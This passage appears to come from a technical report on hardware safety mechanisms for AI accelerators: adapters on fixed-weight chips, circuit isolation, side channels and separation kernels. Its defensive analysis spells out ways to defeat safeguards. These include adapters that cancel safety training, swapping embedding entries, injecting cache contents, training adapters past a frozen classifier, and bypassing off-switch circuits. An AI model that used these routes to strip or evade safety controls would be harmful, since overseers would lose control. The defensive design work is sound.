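Two other research designs, PRIMAL and CHIPSMORE, combine SRAM with resistive memory, which stores each number as the electrical resistance of a tiny cell. A voltage pulse changes the resistance, and the cell keeps its new resistance when the power is off. Writing to the cells is slow and wears them out, so designers prefer to use this memory for weights that seldom change. But the circuits that write to it remain on the chip. As with fuses, the weights are not fixed until the manufacturer permanently disables those circuits.

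### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W. An adapter leaves W alone and adds a second product to the result:

**y = Wx + BAx**

Here A and B are two small matrices. Suppose x contains 4,096 numbers and W has 4,096 rows and columns. With an adapter of *rank* 16, A condenses the 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections, one for each output. A and B each contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072. W contains 16,777,216, so the adapter is 0.8% of the size of W.

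This arrangement suits a chip with fixed weights because the two products do not need to share any memory. The ROM circuits compute Wx, and the circuits beside the SRAM compute BAx. An adder combines them, and the model's next layer receives only the sum.

That addition is the weak point for safety, because an adapter can use it to cancel what the fixed weights compute. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and a large second number makes the model refuse a request. If W passes its inputs through unchanged, the input (3, 5) gives (3, 5). A rank-1 adapter can read the second input and subtract it from the second output, so BAx is (0, −5) and the sum is (3, 0). The fixed circuit still computes the 5, but the rest of the model receives a 0.

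Real models don't reserve one number for refusal. They spread such signals over many numbers, but A can read any weighted mixture of the inputs and B can add to any mixture of the outputs, so the same cancellation is possible in principle. Suppose safety training changed a matrix from W₀ to W₀ + S, and the factory built the sum into the chip. If BA = −S, then

**y = (W₀ + S)x − Sx = W₀x,**

which is what the layer produced before the safety training.

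The cancellation is exact only if S has a rank no higher than the adapter's. For a rank-16 adapter, this means that the whole change can pass through sixteen intermediate numbers. If S has a higher rank, the adapter can remove only part of it. The algebra doesn't show what rank S has in a real model, or whether removing part of it would be enough to change the model's behaviour. But researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning, even with small adapters, can weaken a model's safety training. A model's behaviour can therefore change even when its weights are fixed in silicon. *Taalas HC1*, by the newsletter writer kaitchup, presents this as good news for customers who want to adapt an old model.

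### What fixed weights do limit

An adapter cannot turn the chip's model into just any other model. In the example, the matrix BA has at most rank 16, while W can have rank 4,096, so the adapter leaves most of what W computes unchanged. To replace W entirely, A and B together would need twice as many numbers as W. Fixed weights therefore put a rough ceiling on the model's capability, because nobody can load a much larger model onto HC1.

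The size of the SRAM strengthens this limit. Wang and colleagues calculated how much text ROMA could handle with different amounts of SRAM. With a rank-16 adapter, 64 MB leaves room for 736 tokens and 256 MB for 3,808. The extra 192 MB therefore holds 3,072 tokens, or 16 per megabyte. At that rate, 736 tokens take up 46 MB, which leaves roughly 18 MB for the adapter. A rank-64 adapter would need about 72 MB, which matches Wang and colleagues' finding that it leaves no room for text in 64 MB. Even if a single adapter filled all 288 MB that ROMA has for adapters and cache, its rank would reach only about 256, while the smaller model they designed the chip for works with lists of 3,072 numbers.

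The results for *BitROM* suggest that making the SRAM so small that only tiny adapters fit would not be a good way to keep the model safe. Zhang and colleagues tested adapters on a model with 7 billion weights, using questions about short passages of text. Adapters in three kinds of layer, amounting to 0.22% of the model's weights, raised its score for overlap with the correct answers from 32.5 to 40.8 out of 100. Larger adapters in four other kinds of layer, amounting to 0.37%, raised the score only to 33.1. An adapter's effect thus depends heavily on where it acts, so a limit on size would not reliably limit the effect. The experiment measured usefulness rather than safety, but it shows that a very small adapter can have a large effect.

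### Leaving out the adapter memory

The obvious remedy is to build the chip without support for adapters, but the chip can then do only what its original model does well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-weight model answered 3.8% of the questions exactly right without an adapter and 12.1% with one. The loss was smaller for summarising news, where the model scored 20.9 without an adapter and 23.3 with one. The two versions predicted ordinary text almost equally well. A general chatbot might therefore lose little without adapters, but a specialised product could lose most of its value.

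The owner could also no longer run several services on one set of weights. Wang and colleagues designed ROMA for this use, in which apps with different tasks, such as summarising emails, each have their own adapter. The vendor could no longer correct a fault with an adapter and would have to replace the chip.

Removing adapters is also difficult because the chip still needs rewritable memory for the key-value cache. On ROMA, the same units store and process both the adapters and the cache. If firmware decides which numbers these units multiply, an intruder could load an adapter into the cache's space. To prevent this, the designer would have to hardwire the units' sequence of operations so that the units could use the stored numbers only as keys and values.

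The contents of the cache also need protection. Normally they come from text that the model has read or written. If software could write to the cache directly, it could steer the model by inserting keys and values that correspond to no text, and a check on the incoming text would not detect them. The cache would therefore have to accept keys and values only from the circuits that compute them. That is difficult in designs such as *BitROM*, which keep part of the cache in external memory.

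The Hardwired-Neurons design has no adapters yet, but it has another gap because Liu and colleagues store the model's embedding tables in HBM, which is rewritable. An embedding table holds the list of numbers that represents each token (2,880 numbers per token in this model), and the model looks up that list before doing anything else. If "allow" and "refuse" are single tokens and an intruder swaps their entries, the model will treat an instruction to refuse as an instruction to allow, even though all of its wired weights are intact. Moving the tables into ROM would close this gap but take up more of the chip. Liu and colleagues list adapters among their plans for future work, and adding them would also open the gap that adapters create in other designs.

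Splitting a model across several chips creates another problem. Taalas plans to run larger models on groups of cards, with each card computing some of the layers and passing the results on over a standard PCI Express connection. A computer that relays these results could add its own correction to them, acting as an adapter even if none of the chips had adapter memory.

If a designer closed all these gaps, the chip would apply the same function to every input. Its behaviour would still depend on what people typed, and a prompt that got round the safety training would keep working for as long as the chip was in use. The model also wouldn't qualify as a safety core, because it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis and doesn't limit anything else on the chip.

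### Accepting only signed adapters

A compromise is to keep the adapter memory but let the chip load only adapters that the vendor has signed. A hardwired circuit would compute a short fingerprint of the adapter, called a hash, and check the vendor's signature on it, much as Petrie's blocks check a licence. The vendor could still specialise the model or repair faults.

The check adds a short delay. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a widely used hash function, processes about one byte per clock tick, so at ROMA's clock speed of 500 MHz it would need about 36 milliseconds to check an 18 MB adapter. That is about six times as long as the 5.6 milliseconds ROMA takes to produce the first token of its answer to a 256-token prompt, but a person would hardly notice it, even if the phone changed adapters with every request. The phone could avoid the delay by keeping ten checked adapters in SRAM, but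 they would take up 180 MB and leave room for only about 1,700 tokens of text, less than half of what the chip could otherwise hold.

The circuit must also prevent changes after the check. If software can still write to the SRAM, it can submit a signed adapter and overwrite the numbers once the adapter is approved. Preventing this requires a hardwired lock that lets data into the adapter's part of the memory only through the checking circuit, and clears that part if the check fails. On ROMA, where adapters and cache share the memory, the boundary between them would also have to be fixed. Otherwise, firmware could move it and turn approved adapter space into ordinary cache.

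A signature requirement doesn't stop an intruder from disabling safety training that is itself in an adapter. A vendor might build a plain base model into the ROM and supply its safety training, or a later correction, as a signed adapter held in SRAM. SRAM loses its contents without power, so after every restart the chip would hold only the base model until the adapter was loaded again. An intruder could block the loading without forging a signature. To prevent this, the chip would have to block computation until the required adapter was in place. It would also have to reject older adapters that the vendor had signed before discovering a fault in them, which means storing a minimum version number that can only go up, for instance in fuses.

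The main drawback for users is that they would depend on the vendor. Wang and colleagues present privacy as one advantage of running a model on a phone, but someone who trained an adapter on private letters would have to send it to the vendor for a signature, and an adapter can reveal something about its training data. Companies and researchers would have to wait for approval before each experiment. The vendor would have to test each adapted model before signing it, and could still miss a problem.

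### A separate frozen classifier

The designer could instead leave the adapters open and add a frozen classifier of the kind described earlier, with no adapter memory of its own. It would read both the main model's input text and its output text. An adapter could not cancel anything in this classifier, because BAx is added only to sums inside the main model.

HC1 fits 8 billion weights, together with its SRAM and everything else, into 815 square millimetres. At that density, a classifier with 100 million weights would take up only about 10 square millimetres, or a little over 1% of the chip. Checking a complete answer before releasing it would also cause little delay, because HC1 writes a 500-token answer in about 30 milliseconds at the speed Taalas reports.

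Fixing the whole model in ROM, including its embedding tables, also removes one difficulty of a fixed text filter. An update cannot then renumber the model's tokens, so a classifier wired for that numbering will still identify them correctly. This would not hold on the Hardwired-Neurons chips, whose embedding tables are rewritable.

This option preserves the most freedom to adapt the model, but users will get false alarms, and adapters are likely to increase their number. If a hospital adapts the model to write about drug doses, the chip will produce much more text that resembles what the classifier learned to block, and nobody can retrain the classifier to suit the hospital. The owner would have to accept the false alarms or use a different chip.

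Open adapters also give an attacker a way around the classifier. The attacker can't change the classifier, but can train an adapter until the model's answers take a form that the classifier doesn't recognise. Without adapters, the attacker could vary only the prompts, which is much less powerful. A classifier would therefore give more protection on a chip that accepts only signed adapters, because the vendor could test each adapter together with the classifier before signing it.

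## How far can circuits be physically separated on one die?

A safety core that shares a die with an accelerator may be only a few micrometres from neighbouring circuits. To separate them, designers must ensure that the only wires connecting them are those the design needs. They can do this thoroughly and check the result with a program. Influence that doesn't need a dedicated wire is much harder to prevent, because circuits on one die usually share a power supply and a piece of silicon, and they heat each other. Moving the core to another die removes only some of these links.

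### Moats and drawbridges

Stray connections are hardest to rule out on an FPGA, where wiring and switches take up about 90% of the silicon. The software that lays out a design uses the fastest routes, so it often tangles two circuits together and makes it hard to tell where one ends. *Moats and Drawbridges* (Huffmire, Brotherton and colleagues, 2007) proposed four measures for keeping circuits apart on an ordinary FPGA: surrounding each circuit with a strip of unused hardware, checking every connection that crosses the strip, having circuits take fixed turns on a shared bus, and erasing old configurations.

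The strip is called a moat. An FPGA's logic forms a grid of blocks, and its wires run in segments between switches. On the chips that Huffmire and colleagues studied, a segment spans one, two or six blocks, or a whole row or column. A moat is a ring of blocks in which every switch is off. But a six-block segment can pass over a two-block moat without meeting a switch there, so a moat works only under two conditions:

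1. The moat is at least w blocks wide on every side.
2. The circuit inside uses no segment longer than w.

A program can check both by reading the bitstream, without any knowledge of what the circuit does.

A narrow moat saves space but forces the circuit to use short segments, so signals have to pass through more switches. Huffmire and colleagues measured this by routing 20 standard test circuits in simulation. Banning only the longest segments, which a six-block moat requires, made little difference. Banning the six-block segments as well, for a two-block moat, made the circuits 14.9% larger and their slowest paths 18.9% slower on average. To find the best width, the researchers compared the useful area with the total area used:

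**utilisation = area with unrestricted routing / (area with restricted routing + area of moats)**

On an FPGA of 192 by 116 blocks, a two-block moat was best for two to 120 circuits. For a single circuit, a six-block moat was best and took up 12% of the chip.

Isolating a safety core would take up less area than that because the core is small. A core of 20 by 20 blocks with a six-block moat occupies a 32-by-32 square, so the moat adds 1,024 − 400 = 624 blocks. That is more than the core itself but under 3% of the chip. A core with sixteen times the area would need only about 3.3 times as many moat blocks, because the moat grows with the core's perimeter, not its area.

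Huffmire, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *Security Primitives for Reconfigurable Hardware-Based Systems*, later found a way to allow long segments in the middle of a circuit, where they cannot reach a neighbour. The program only has to inspect segments that start close enough to the edge to cross the moat. For a segment of length L and a moat of width M, the depth it has to search is

**D = L − M if L ≥ M, and 0 otherwise.**

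With a two-block moat, the program checks six-block segments to a depth of four blocks. The moat can be left out if the program checks every segment that could cross the border. In tests on three systems, the worst slowdown was 2.61%, and one system ran slightly faster than before. In a system with seven circuits, the program had to check 72% of the connections without a moat but 37.5% with a six-block moat. Huffmire and colleagues recommend leaving out the moat unless the chip has to repeat the check while running. For a small safety core, a wide moat seems better because it takes up little space and simplifies the check.

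On a hardwired chip, the designer has to apply these rules to the layout only once, before manufacture. If the die also contains reconfigurable logic, someone has to recheck that part whenever its bitstream changes.

A completely isolated circuit would be useless, so the researchers allow specified connections, called *drawbridges*. The designer writes a file that lists where each circuit lies and which connections it may have. A program then traces every wire in the finished bitstream and reports any connection that isn't listed. Because it checks the bitstream itself, it also detects connections added by a faulty or malicious design tool. Checking each of seven designs took between 2 and 72 seconds on a notebook computer. When only one region had changed, rechecking just the wires that entered or left it reduced the time for one test from 22.8 seconds to 0.15.

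The tracing program checks where wires go but not what they carry. In one of the researchers' examples, a circuit blurs the faces in a surveillance video before the video reaches the network. Tracing can confirm that the camera has no direct connection to the network, but it can't confirm that the blurring works.

Circuits often share a bus, a set of wires that they take turns using. The time one circuit waits can reveal information about another. Two circuits that are not supposed to communicate can use such delays as a *covert channel*, a route for information that was not built for that purpose. To prevent this, Huffmire and colleagues give each circuit a fixed turn, whether or not it has data to send. An arbiter controls the turns and delivers data from memory only to the circuit that requested it. Fixed turns waste capacity because, with four circuits, each gets a quarter of the bus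 even when the other three are idle. A single central arbiter needed 146 units of logic, compared with 169 for a version split among the circuits, and was almost as fast.

The fourth measure deals with FPGAs that load a new circuit into one region while the rest keeps running. Data from the old circuit can remain in the region's memory cells, so a controller reads the configuration one column at a time, clears the stored values and writes the column back. At the speeds the researchers give, clearing a whole chip this way takes about 2 milliseconds for the smallest they list and 133 milliseconds for the largest. They warn that the controller has to be trustworthy, because it could change a circuit instead of clearing it. It could also change a safety core built in reconfigurable logic, which is a strong reason to hardwire the core.

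### Cost in a complete system

*Designing Secure Systems on Reconfigurable Hardware* (Huffmire, Brotherton and colleagues, 2008) applied these ideas to a working system on one FPGA. The system had two processors, one handling a fingerprint reader and the other an internet connection, which shared a memory and an encryption circuit. The team divided the chip into seven regions and put a reference monitor on the bus. For each request, the monitor receives the sender's identity, the operation and the address, and outputs one bit that allows or blocks the request.

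Six-block moats took up 28% of the chip but lengthened the clock period by at most 1.81%. The reference monitor added only about 1% to the system's logic, but it lowered the maximum clock speed from 73.52 to 65.10 MHz and added one clock tick to each bus access. At full speed, an average access took 411 nanoseconds instead of 350, or 17% longer. Checking the traffic thus slowed this system more than separating the circuits did, although Huffmire and colleagues describe the overhead as small.

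The monitor was also in reconfigurable logic, so its moat protected it from neighbouring circuits but could not stop a new bitstream from changing it. The team left some problems for later work, including automatic detection of covert channels and attacks that flood the monitor with illegal requests.

### An FPGA maker's current rules

AMD, which makes both FPGAs and accelerators, now offers a similar method for government cryptography and safety-critical equipment. AMD's *Isolation Design Flow for Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoCs and UltraScale+ FPGAs* (2023) sets the goal of single-fault isolation, meaning that no single fault should break the separation between two regions.

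AMD calls the strip a fence. According to Hackster's *MicroZed Chronicles*, an engineering blog, at least one unused block must lie between isolated functions. AMD's *Zynq 7000 SoCs or 7 Series FPGAs Isolation Design Flow Lab* (2023), which covers an older family of chips, counts a block as part of a fence only if it is in its default, unused state and contains no signal from any isolated region. One block can be enough because a long wire segment carrying such a signal through the fence would violate this rule.

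AMD's *Floorplan Process* (2023) explains that regions that need to communicate must lie next to each other with a fence between them. Their signals cross the fence on approved routes. A verification program checks the planned layout and then the finished one. It applies six design rules, according to AMD's *Vivado IDF Verifier VIV Checks 1 2 3 and 4*. AMD's *Isolation Design Flow + Dynamic Function eXchange Example Application Note* (2024) shows how to combine isolation with changes to a running chip.

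According to Hackster's guide, an engineer can exempt chip-wide clock signals from the isolation rules. A design can then pass every check even though the safety core shares a clock with the circuits it is supposed to limit.

### What a gap does not separate

A gap in the wiring leaves at least five shared things in place:

- **Power supply.** Circuits on a die usually draw current from the same metal grid. If the shared part of the grid has a resistance of 0.1 milliohm, a sudden extra 500 amperes in the accelerator lowers the core's voltage by 50 millivolts. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and a signal that arrives after the clock tick can leave a wrong value in the circuit.
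- **Clock.** A core with its own oscillator avoids the problems of a shared clock, although the oscillator's speed still varies somewhat with voltage and temperature.
- **Silicon.** Fast-switching circuits send small currents into the silicon underneath them, called the substrate. Designers can reduce the effect on neighbours with grounded rings or an insulating layer below the transistors.
- **Heat.** An accelerator that uses hundreds of watts warms everything around it. Heat changes how fast the core's transistors switch and makes them age sooner.
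- **Package.** The core and the accelerator depend on the same cooler and solder joints, and often on the same voltage regulator on the circuit board.

A slow clock makes a safety core much less sensitive to small voltage drops. At 10 MHz, the core has 100 nanoseconds for a calculation that may take 5 nanoseconds, so the result would still arrive in time if the transistors became ten times slower. But a slow clock doesn't help if the voltage falls so far that the counter loses its contents. For that case, the core needs a separate supply or a circuit that stops the accelerator when the voltage is too low.

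Engineers call these unintended physical routes *side channels*. Much of the research on them concerns the theft of encryption keys, but a core that holds only a public key has no secret key to steal. The greater danger for such a core is that a neighbouring circuit causes it to make a wrong decision. Covert channels also matter if the core's job is to block a connection, because circuits on either side of the core could bypass it by exchanging data through the power supply.

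### Effects that researchers have measured

The effect with the shortest range is leakage between neighbouring wires. Giechaskiel, Eguro and Rasmussen showed in *Leakier Wires* that the signal on a long FPGA wire leaks into the wires beside it, and Holcomb notes in *Physical Security in FPGA circuits* (2025) that researchers have observed this on both Xilinx and Intel chips. Feichter (2022), in a student presentation summarising earlier experiments, gives a rate of 6,000 bits per second for this channel. The leakage occurs only when the two wires are very close, and a strip of unused logic between the circuits prevents it.

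Heat reaches further than the wire channel but carries far less information, because a chip warms and cools slowly. Feichter gives a rate of one bit per second. At 16 bits per token, that is one token every 16 seconds, while the wire channel could carry 375 tokens per second. Both channels are too slow to move a large model in any useful time. Sending 500 GB of weights over the wire channel, at 6,000 bits per second, would take about 21 years. Either channel could still carry a short instruction or a key.

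The power supply is the hardest shared connection to remove because it reaches every circuit. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a 2025 survey, describes an experiment by Gnad and colleagues in which one circuit on an FPGA measured voltage changes caused by another. The team recovered about half of the bytes in an encryption key from up to 100,000 measurements, made in under three hours. They also caused errors in the encryption circuit, which is more worrying for a safety core because similar errors could make it reach the wrong decision. The survey reports a similar leak on an ordinary microcontroller, where software outside a protected area learned about secret calculations inside it, so such leaks do not require reconfigurable logic.

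An attacker who disturbs the voltage usually has to keep doing so, which gives a voltage monitor a chance to detect the attack. *FLARE* (2025) reports that interfering with the part of a shared FPGA that loads configurations can cause errors in neighbouring circuits that persist after the attack ends. A moat does not protect against this, because the fault enters with the configuration.

Circuits on separate dies can still send signals to each other. Some large FPGAs consist of several dies in one package, and *Reading Between the Dies* (Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, 2019) demonstrated covert channels from one die to another. Even separate circuit boards may not be far enough apart. *Cross-board Power-Based FPGA, CPU, and GPU Covert Channels* (Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer) showed that CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs on different boards could send signals to an FPGA through a shared power supply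 unit. *Covert-channels in FPGA-enabled SmartSSDs* (Trochatos, Etim and Szefer, 2025) demonstrated channels with close to 100% accuracy in storage drives that contain an FPGA.

These experiments probably overstate the danger from an AI accelerator whose logic is hardwired. On an FPGA, an attacker can often build circuits to sense or disturb the voltage. Software on an accelerator can only change how hard the existing circuits work and read whatever sensors the chip provides. But the cross-board experiment shows that an ordinary GPU workload can be enough to send a signal.

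### How Annex E scores shared failures

Safety engineers have long had to estimate how often one cause will disable two circuits at once, even without an attacker. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and Annex E of Part 2 (2010 edition) covers two redundant safety channels on a single die. Redundancy is useful only if the channels rarely fail together. The standard uses β for the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel.

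Annex E gives every such chip a starting β of 33%. The designer adds percentage points for features that make a shared failure more likely, such as relying on a watchdog timer on the same die, and subtracts points for protective measures, such as separate power pins for each channel and structures that isolate the channels from each other. The final score must not exceed 25%. A design with 10 penalty points would need at least 18 points of credit, since 33 + 10 − 18 = 25. Each channel also needs its own physical area, inputs and outputs. Even a design that passes can reach only the third of the standard's four safety levels.

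A β of 25% is high enough to cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure rate λ of 100 per billion hours, and engineers test and repair both channels once a year, or every T = 8,760 hours. The rate at which both fail is roughly

**λ²T + βλ.**

The first term, for two unrelated failures in the same year, is about 0.09 per billion hours. The second, for failures with a shared cause, is 25. It would fall to 2 if the channels were on separate chips with a β of 2%. Removing shared causes of failure would help much more than making each channel more reliable.

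Annex E doesn't fit a safety core exactly, because the accelerator isn't a second copy of the core, but its penalties and credits are a useful checklist for any protective circuit on a shared die. Its score also assumes that failures are accidental. Someone who finds a fault that disables both the core and its backup can trigger it at will.

### Moving the core off the die

A designer who wants the core and the accelerator to share less can put them on separate dies. There are several ways to do this, which give the core different amounts of access to the accelerator.

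| Arrangement | What the core and accelerator still share | What the core can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moat on one die | Silicon, package, heat and usually power | Any signal on the die | One cause can affect both |
| Separate chiplet | Package, some heat and often power | Signals that leave the accelerator die | Links between dies are easier to probe |
| Monitoring interposer | Package, heat and power wiring | All traffic between chiplets | No view inside a chiplet |
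| Stacked control die | Package, heat and usually power | Chosen points inside the computing die | Heat and complex assembly |
| Separate chip | Circuit board and often its power supply | Signals on the accelerator's pins | An owner can disconnect it more easily |

A separate chiplet can have its own clock and voltage regulator, and a different factory can make it with larger, simpler transistors. However, its signals have to travel between dies, and Amrouch, Joseph and colleagues warn in *Advancing European Semiconductor and Chiplet Innovation Through the Bavarian Chip Design Center* (2026) that these links are easier to reach and probe than wires inside a die. Their project at the Technical University of Munich and the research organisation Fraunhofer combines processors with extra security functions and AI accelerators for small devices.

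The Munich project uses two identical chiplets, each with a security-enhanced processor, a matrix multiplier and a reconfigurable array, rather than putting security on a separate chiplet. The team assumes that an attacker may read or alter data on the wiring between the chiplets, so the link encrypts each packet and checks it for tampering. In one planned arrangement, a chiplet passes on data that it cannot read. The link needs only 18 pins, with eight data lanes in each direction.

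A safety core on its own chiplet could use the same kind of link, but the encryption circuits would make the core larger and harder to verify, and the core would have to store a secret key. The Munich design also has not been built yet. Amrouch and colleagues plan to send the chiplet for manufacture in the second quarter of 2027 and start assembling the two-chiplet system in early 2028.

Mohammed Nabeel and colleagues have proposed putting the security functions in the *interposer*, a slice of silicon that sits under the chiplets and carries the wiring between them. An interposer usually contains only wires, but theirs also has circuits that check each memory request against a set of rules. The chiplets can come from untrusted suppliers, as long as a trusted one makes the interposer. The design helps satisfy Anderson's "always invoked" requirement, because the chiplets can reach each other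 only through the interposer. Many accelerators already use an interposer to connect to their HBM, so a monitor there could observe the weights as they arrive. It could not observe anything that stays inside one die, such as the traffic between Jalapeño's compute units.

Jonathan Valamehr and colleagues, including several members of Huffmire's team, suggested stacking a control die on top of a computing die. Short vertical connections let the control die read, redirect, override or disable selected signals, even deep inside the computing die. The manufacturer has to include connection points in the computing die, but can sell the same die with or without the control die.

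Making the control die optional suits a manufacturer with only a few security-conscious customers, but it is a weakness for a safety core because someone in the supply chain could leave the die out and still have a working accelerator. A better design would make the computing die depend on a signal from the control die, like the voltage in the pin example. Cooling is also a problem because a die on top of an accelerator either sits in the path of its heat or has to be very thin.

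A separate chip shares the least with the accelerator. It can have its own package and power source, and software on the accelerator can reach its circuits only through the connections between them. It can also be ready sooner. In *Part II*, a report on hardware for checking how AI developers use their chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that accelerators with built-in monitoring would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without it in frontier development. Companies could add a separate part to existing machines much earlier, for instance by replacing the component that connects an accelerator to the network. But Petrie and Aarne warn that an added part may be easier for an attacker to detach, and that someone could divert accelerators before the part is installed.

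### One core or thousands of blocks

The designs discussed so far put the protective circuit in one place, but Petrie's off-switch design spreads thousands of security blocks through the computing logic. *Part II*, which Petrie co-authored, states that deep integration makes a mechanism harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit and harder to move to other accelerators.

A single core is easier to audit largely because it has less border to inspect. If a designer divides a square core into k equal squares with the same total area, their combined border is √k times as long, so ten thousand blocks have 100 times as much border as one core. Auditors could verify the circuit inside a block once and reuse the result, but they would still have to check the surroundings of every copy.

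Surrounding the blocks with moats would also defeat much of their purpose. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control, to make tampering risky. Each block is therefore close to circuits in the changeable part of the chip and probably shares their power supply.

Petrie accepts these drawbacks because he wants to stop an owner who has the chips in a laboratory. The main adversary he considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The project could bypass a single core with a few ion-beam cuts and repeat them on every chip. Thousands of blocks would require thousands of precise cuts per chip, and Petrie notes that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the smallest features on modern accelerators.

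Voltage attacks are a harder test for Petrie's design. He argues that they are unreliable against even one circuit, so an attacker would have little chance of fooling thousands at once. This is convincing if the blocks fail independently, but identical blocks on one power supply may react to the same voltage drop in the same way, which is the kind of shared failure that Annex E penalises. Petrie's proposals reduce this risk: each block would run its checks at random times, some blocks would use different designs, and a detector would reset a block's allowance if it detected interference. Like the rest of his design, these proposals are untested.

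The claim that no computation can avoid the blocks is also hard to audit. Petrie says auditors should inspect the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path, and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. For a single core that stops the clock, auditors would only have to trace the clock wiring to each compute unit, though they would still need to inspect finished chips. *Part II* suggests making the protective circuits dedicated blocks with a published design, so that outsiders can audit them even if the rest of the accelerator stays secret.

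The choice between one isolated core and thousands of scattered blocks depends mainly on the adversary. One isolated core is enough against a model or a remote intruder if neither can reach its power, clock or settings, and it is much easier to verify. Scattered blocks may be worth the extra auditing if the chip's owner could alter the circuits with an ion beam. A chip could use both, with an isolated core that limits what software can do and scattered blocks that stop the chip if someone removes the core. The blocks would need a reliable signal that the core is still present, and an attacker could target that signal.

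## Which data connections to the core must be restricted?

The core in the pin example has only two connections, one wire that brings in the voltage and another that stops the clock. Most other cores need more. A core that counts operations needs a signal from the compute units, and one that releases only signed output has to read that output first. Each extra connection gives the changeable part another way to reach the core.

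The core must be able to observe and stop the changeable part, which must not be able to alter the core, deprive it of data or time, or block its signals. A standard bus that lets the core read the accelerator's memory will usually also let the accelerator write to the core's memory, unless the designer prevents it.

### Rushby's separation kernel

John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) illustrates the problem with a device that encrypts a computer's messages. The device's "red" part handles readable messages from the computer, and its "black" part sends packets to a network. Readable text must never reach the network, so messages pass from red to black through an encryption unit. But the network needs each packet's address in readable form, so a second channel, the bypass, carries the addresses. Because the red software is too complex to verify, Rushby puts a small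 checker called a censor on the bypass to make sure the traffic looks like addresses, not text.

Red and black have to communicate, but they should do so only through the encryption unit and the censored bypass. If each part sits in its own box, an inspector can confirm this by looking at the cables. To get the same result on one computer, Rushby proposed a *separation kernel*, a small program that gives each part an environment indistinguishable from a box of its own. On an AI chip, the red part would correspond to the accelerator, the black part to the link to the outside world, and the censor to a core that checks outgoing data.

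Even a good censor can let some hidden data through. If an address field has four permitted values, the red part can send two bits per packet by choosing among them, or 2,000 bits per second at a thousand packets per second. Rushby's goal for the censor was to reduce such traffic to an acceptable level.

Rushby suggested proving that no hidden channel exists by cutting the permitted channels on paper. Suppose red and black communicate through a shared memory location X. The engineer replaces X with two locations, X1 for red and X2 for black. If red and black are then completely isolated, he reasoned, X was their only channel. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) reports that this argument has a subtle flaw, but that the method for proving complete isolation needed only minor corrections.

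One working separation kernel, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer at a British research establishment. It used only about 5,000 words of memory, partly because it did so little. Each part had its own devices and a permanent section of memory, and kept the processor until it voluntarily released it. Rushby could accept this because a part that never released the processor would make the device unreliable but would not leak anything. A safety core that shared a processor this way might never get its turn, and then it could not stop the accelerator, so it needs its own circuits that run all the time.

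### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined isolation exactly, as *noninterference*. One domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second later observes.

The test compares two histories. Write α for a sequence of actions by the accelerator and the core, and purge(α) for the same sequence with every accelerator action deleted. The accelerator does not interfere with the core if, for every sequence α and every core action a,

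**output of a after α = output of a after purge(α).**

Suppose the core counts clock ticks, and the sequence is a tick, a write by the accelerator and another tick. The core then reads its counter. After the purged sequence, which contains only the two ticks, the counter reads 2. If it also reads 2 after the full sequence, the write made no difference. If it reads 1, the write cleared the counter, so the accelerator has interfered.

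Engineers cannot test every sequence, because there is no limit to how long a sequence can be. A theorem that Rushby restates reduces the task to three conditions on single steps:

1. If two states of the chip look the same to the core, the core's next action gives the same output in both.
2. If two states look the same to the core, they still look the same after the same action in each.
3. An action by the accelerator leaves the core's view of the chip unchanged.

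A verification program can check these conditions for a small core. The proof covers only what the engineers put in their model, so it doesn't rule out side channels through the supply voltage if they leave that out.

The pin core can meet this definition because its decision depends only on a voltage from outside. A core that releases signed output fails it. When the accelerator writes a correctly signed answer, the core releases it, but in the purged sequence there is no answer to release. The outputs differ, so the accelerator has interfered. Any core that uses the accelerator's data to make decisions also fails, because deleting that data would change some of them. Even an operation counter fails, since the accelerator's work changes the count.

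The designer can still confine this influence to one route. Rushby's 1992 report covers policies under which red may affect black only through an intermediary. On an AI chip, the intermediary could be a small checker, the only circuit that handles the accelerator's data. Its single output wire would control whether a gate opens. An 80-byte message can take 2⁶⁴⁰ forms, but the gate would receive only one bit. Engineers could then prove that the accelerator has no other way to affect the gate. They would still have to specify what the checker should accept, which Rushby treats as a separate problem.

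Researchers have often made mistakes with such exceptions. Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's first method for handling them was incorrect, and so was a theorem in later work by Haigh and Young. He used a computer to check the proof of his own version. These errors are a good reason to give a core as few permitted channels as possible.

### Shared memory and direct memory access

If the core keeps its counter or limit in memory that the accelerator can write to, the accelerator can change it. Huffmire, Brotherton and colleagues, in *Managing Security in FPGA-Based Embedded Systems* (2008), note that most embedded devices have unprotected memory. The usual restriction is a reference monitor on the bus, like the one in their fingerprint-reader system. A safety core needs so little memory that it can go further and keep its counter and limit in registers that have no address on the shared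 bus, so no request can reach them.

If the core checks an answer in shared memory, the accelerator can replace the answer between the check and the release, just as software could overwrite an approved adapter. The core should therefore copy the answer into private memory, then check and release the copy. At four bytes per token, a 500-token answer takes up 2,000 bytes, so a small buffer is enough.

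*Direct memory access* (DMA) lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor. On most machines in 1981, DMA bypassed the memory protection, so the designers of the Secure User Environment excluded DMA altogether. AI accelerators need DMA to move large amounts of data between memory and the compute units.

Modern chips can place a memory management unit between memory and the devices that use DMA, to check every address. *A Design Flow to Securely Isolate FPGA Bus Transactions in Heterogeneous SoCs* isolates two AMD deep-learning processors from time-critical circuits on the same chip. It uses Arm's version of the memory management unit and two extra circuits that control the information sent over the bus.

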